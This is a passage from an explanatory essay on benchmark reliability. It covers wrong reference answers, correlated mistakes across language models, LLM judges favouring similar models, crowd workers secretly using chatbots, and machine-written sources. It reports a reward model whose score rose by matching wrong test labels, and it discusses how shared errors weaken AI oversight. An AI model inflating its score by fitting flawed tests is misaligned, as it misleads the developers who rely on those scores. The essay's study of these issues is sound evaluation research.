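The audit also found a case similar to System B. Reward models score other models' replies, and developers use these scores in training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel had detected, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It may have learned from public data that overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Either way, its mistakes raised its score, so a developer who looked only at the total would have overestimated how well it judged replies.

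This kind of audit catches a bad reference only when the best models' answers contradict it. If the models all share the error, their answers match the reference and the question looks sound. SimpleQA Verified has a milder version of the problem, since Haas and colleagues used search-equipped models to look for conflicts but also consulted the original web sources. Audits by models are good at finding typing errors and careless labels, but worst at finding the machine-made errors that could reverse a ranking.

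Human judgements used to supervise AI are no easier to check. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the better reply. Its method flagged 450 pairs, and models from three companies then reviewed the labels. The number of confirmed errors fell from 191 to 38 when all three models had to agree. When a person prefers one reply and two of the three models prefer the other, it is hard to tell which judgement is wrong.

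### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models' wrong answers match more often than chance would predict, although developers often assume that models from different companies will have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using stored replies from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent by chance.

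Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong because the reference answer was wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives a possible example from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The listed answer to one question was B, but every model tested chose D.

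In the ranking example, System B repeats the reference in 70 of its 80 errors, or 88 per cent. If both systems instead repeated it in 60 per cent of their errors, which is Kim and colleagues' average, A would score 75.9 per cent and B 78.1, so the order would still be reversed. However, 60 per cent is probably too high for a test in which systems write their own answers, because a question about a date has far more possible wrong answers than one with three wrong options to choose from.

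The same study also shows how the mechanism operates when a model's answers replace the reference answers. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge and counted other models as correct when they agreed with it. The judges inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

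Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.147 / 0.347, or 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also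 uses the probability each model gave to every option.

Nine models then judged free-text replies from 39 others to questions in 14 subjects, without seeing the reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is because better models tend to be more like the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

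Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. This is a problem for using strong models to supervise other strong models. However, the study shows only a correlation, it measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and its models are nearly two years old.

Shared mistakes limit training as well as testing. In another of their experiments, smaller models labelled the examples used to train larger ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 points from 75.1 per cent, and the gain was greater where the two models' mistakes had differed more. A supervising model can correct a larger model's mistake only if it does not make the same mistake itself. If both have learned the wrong year for the market hall, training on the supervisor's label reinforces the error.

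Later work suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading judges from different companies, each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that each err on 8 per cent of questions would both be wrong on about 4.9 per cent, instead of 0.6 per cent. In up to 28 per cent of the study's comparisons between systems, there was a statistically significant winner when every judge's vote counted as separate evidence, but not when the analysis allowed for shared errors.

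Adding more judges does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the right answer did not always win the vote.

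Shared errors are much rarer in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never all wrong on any of 530 mathematics problems, but they were all wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions, and those six were all in chemistry and physics. The count of six is too high, because in one case all four models gave a reaction's energy per mole and the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram.

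### When human raters ask a chatbot

Human raters can correct errors that models share, but only if the raters do the work themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise texts. The researchers estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a detector trained for the task.

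A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at around 30 per cent among workers given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Chatbots summarise quickly and well, so these figures may be too high for other work, such as choosing the better of two replies. Both studies are from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

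Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The most experienced researchers reported this more often, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. The 44 per cent is a share of researchers, not of answers, so it does not show whether workers' use of language models has grown since 2023.

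Of the 44 who noticed such answers, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label and six kept them without any special treatment (some handled different cases differently). Later users of those six datasets cannot tell which supposedly human answers came from a machine. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Many more errors can get through when raters don't check independently. Suppose a draft reference answer is wrong, and each of three raters has an 80 per cent chance of noticing when working alone. All three will miss the error in 0.8 per cent of cases. If they all put the question to the same chatbot, and it repeats the error half the time, they will miss it in 50 per cent of cases, but the dataset will still record three human checks. Asking raters for a supporting web page, as Cheng and colleagues did, makes the error harder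 to miss, unless the page contains the same error because of circular sourcing.

### What researchers have measured so far

Nobody appears to have measured a case in which machine text from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow or OpenStreetMap distorted the results of a real test. There is separate evidence that tests take answers from these projects, that some of those answers are wrong, and that models often make the same mistakes.

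The closest study is a simulation by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*. They used Flores, a translation test made of Wikipedia sentences and their translations into many languages. They kept the English sentences but replaced the reference translations in 11 languages with GPT-4o-mini's. They then scored several translation programs with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

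Most scores rose, and one ranking reversed. In French, a program from the Helsinki-NLP group had led one from Facebook by 88.39 to 87.04. With references written by GPT-4o-mini, Facebook's program led by 96.75 to 89.40. A translation program gains points if its wording resembles the reference, so even a correct machine-written reference can favour one system over another. But Huang and colleagues replaced every reference in those languages, while in practice machine text would probably affect only a small part of a test.

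They also simulated a model looking things up. Models answered more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about stories from Wikinews, Wikipedia's sister site for news, with access to either the original stories or machine-revised versions. Revision by a GPT model made little difference, but revision by Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly lowered accuracy. In one story, the French president had questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect Kharkiv. The revised version merged this with a British statement, and a model then answered "the U.K." instead of "France". Gemini 3's revisions caused less damage, so newer models may preserve more detail.

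A rough calculation suggests that the effect on a carefully checked test is still small. Suppose a fifth of the articles behind a test are machine-written, a tenth of the facts taken from them are wrong, and human checkers catch four in five of the errors. Then 0.4 per cent of the reference answers are machine-made errors. Even if one system repeats these errors as readily as System B and another as rarely as System A, their ranking can reverse only if they are less than 0.3 points apart on the sound questions. FACTS Parametric has a margin of error of about two points, so such a small lead would be unreliable anyway.

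The same articles would do more harm in a test that a program assembled without human checks. Two per cent of the references would be wrong, which is enough to hide a lead of 1.4 points. Only the figure of one-fifth comes from an actual estimate, which covered new articles and drafts. Most tests also draw on older articles, which should contain less machine text.

A researcher could replace these guesses with measurements. Half of the FACTS Parametric questions are public, and Cheng and colleagues list a Wikipedia page with each answer in their printed examples. The page's edit history shows when the answer was added. Any answer added before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not come from ChatGPT. The researcher could check the later answers against sources that do not depend on Wikipedia, correct the mistakes and see whether the ranking changed, though it would be harder to tell which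 mistakes came from a machine.

### Which tests can do without volunteers' answers

Many serious tests no longer take their answers from volunteers, so lost provenance matters much less for them. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions that experts wrote for it. Programming tests increasingly run the code. *CodeGolf Bench* (2026) has 115 problems and counts a solution as correct only if it passes hidden test cases. *BenchMeUp* (2026) builds new programming tests on request, and one of them includes 37 code changes that developers accepted into real projects in 2026. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. In all these cases, an error on Stack Overflow or Wikipedia has no direct effect on the score.

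These methods also have errors. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions alone. Software tests can be too lenient. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra test cases exposed wrong solutions that a popular benchmark had accepted. Tests can also be too strict. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a checking program for one task that could not load files made by the software it was supposed to test.

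Such faults are easier to fix than a false date in an encyclopedia, because anyone can rerun the code and add a test case without knowing who wrote it. But the rerun has to use a separately written check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found errors shared by the program that generated the reference answers and the one that replayed them, so the replay confirmed the mistakes.

Expert questions also take a lot of work to prepare. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), which tests how well AI assistants explain code, has only 15 questions, partly because each needed a detailed marking guide. Each question makes up almost 7 per cent of the test, so the test can't distinguish between two similar systems.

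Many new factual questions still depend on existing sources for their answers. OpenAI's trainers wrote the SimpleQA questions themselves but used Wikipedia for about four-fifths of them. No program can calculate when an Algerian painter was born or which television station first showed a Canadian series, so somebody has to find a source, and for obscure subjects there may be only one within easy reach. An expert could visit an archive instead, but hardly anyone will do that for thousands of questions.

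Questions about recent events have the same problem, and copies from 2022 cannot help with them. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice that a fact has changed. It uses 2,078 deaths and 751 changes in office from Wikidata, all dated between February and June 2026, with questions generated from the related Wikipedia articles. An official register would be a better reference where one exists. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which covers Vietnam's 2025 local government reform, links its test passages to dated versions of Wikipedia articles where possible. Later researchers can then find the edits behind the passages, though the passages may still be wrong.

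It is also hard to test AI on smaller languages and local subjects without volunteers. A Korean article may be a machine translation of the English one, so a test writer who finds the same date in both may have only one source for it. A test based on a map needs a reliable image or a visit to confirm that a building exists.

Programming is split more evenly between what a machine can check and what needs human judgment. Running the code shows whether it gives the right output for the cases tested, but not whether an explanation is accurate, which of two working methods will be easier to maintain, or whether a warning can safely be ignored. Programmers used to argue about such questions under Stack Overflow answers, and testing AI advice on them still requires someone experienced to judge the reply.
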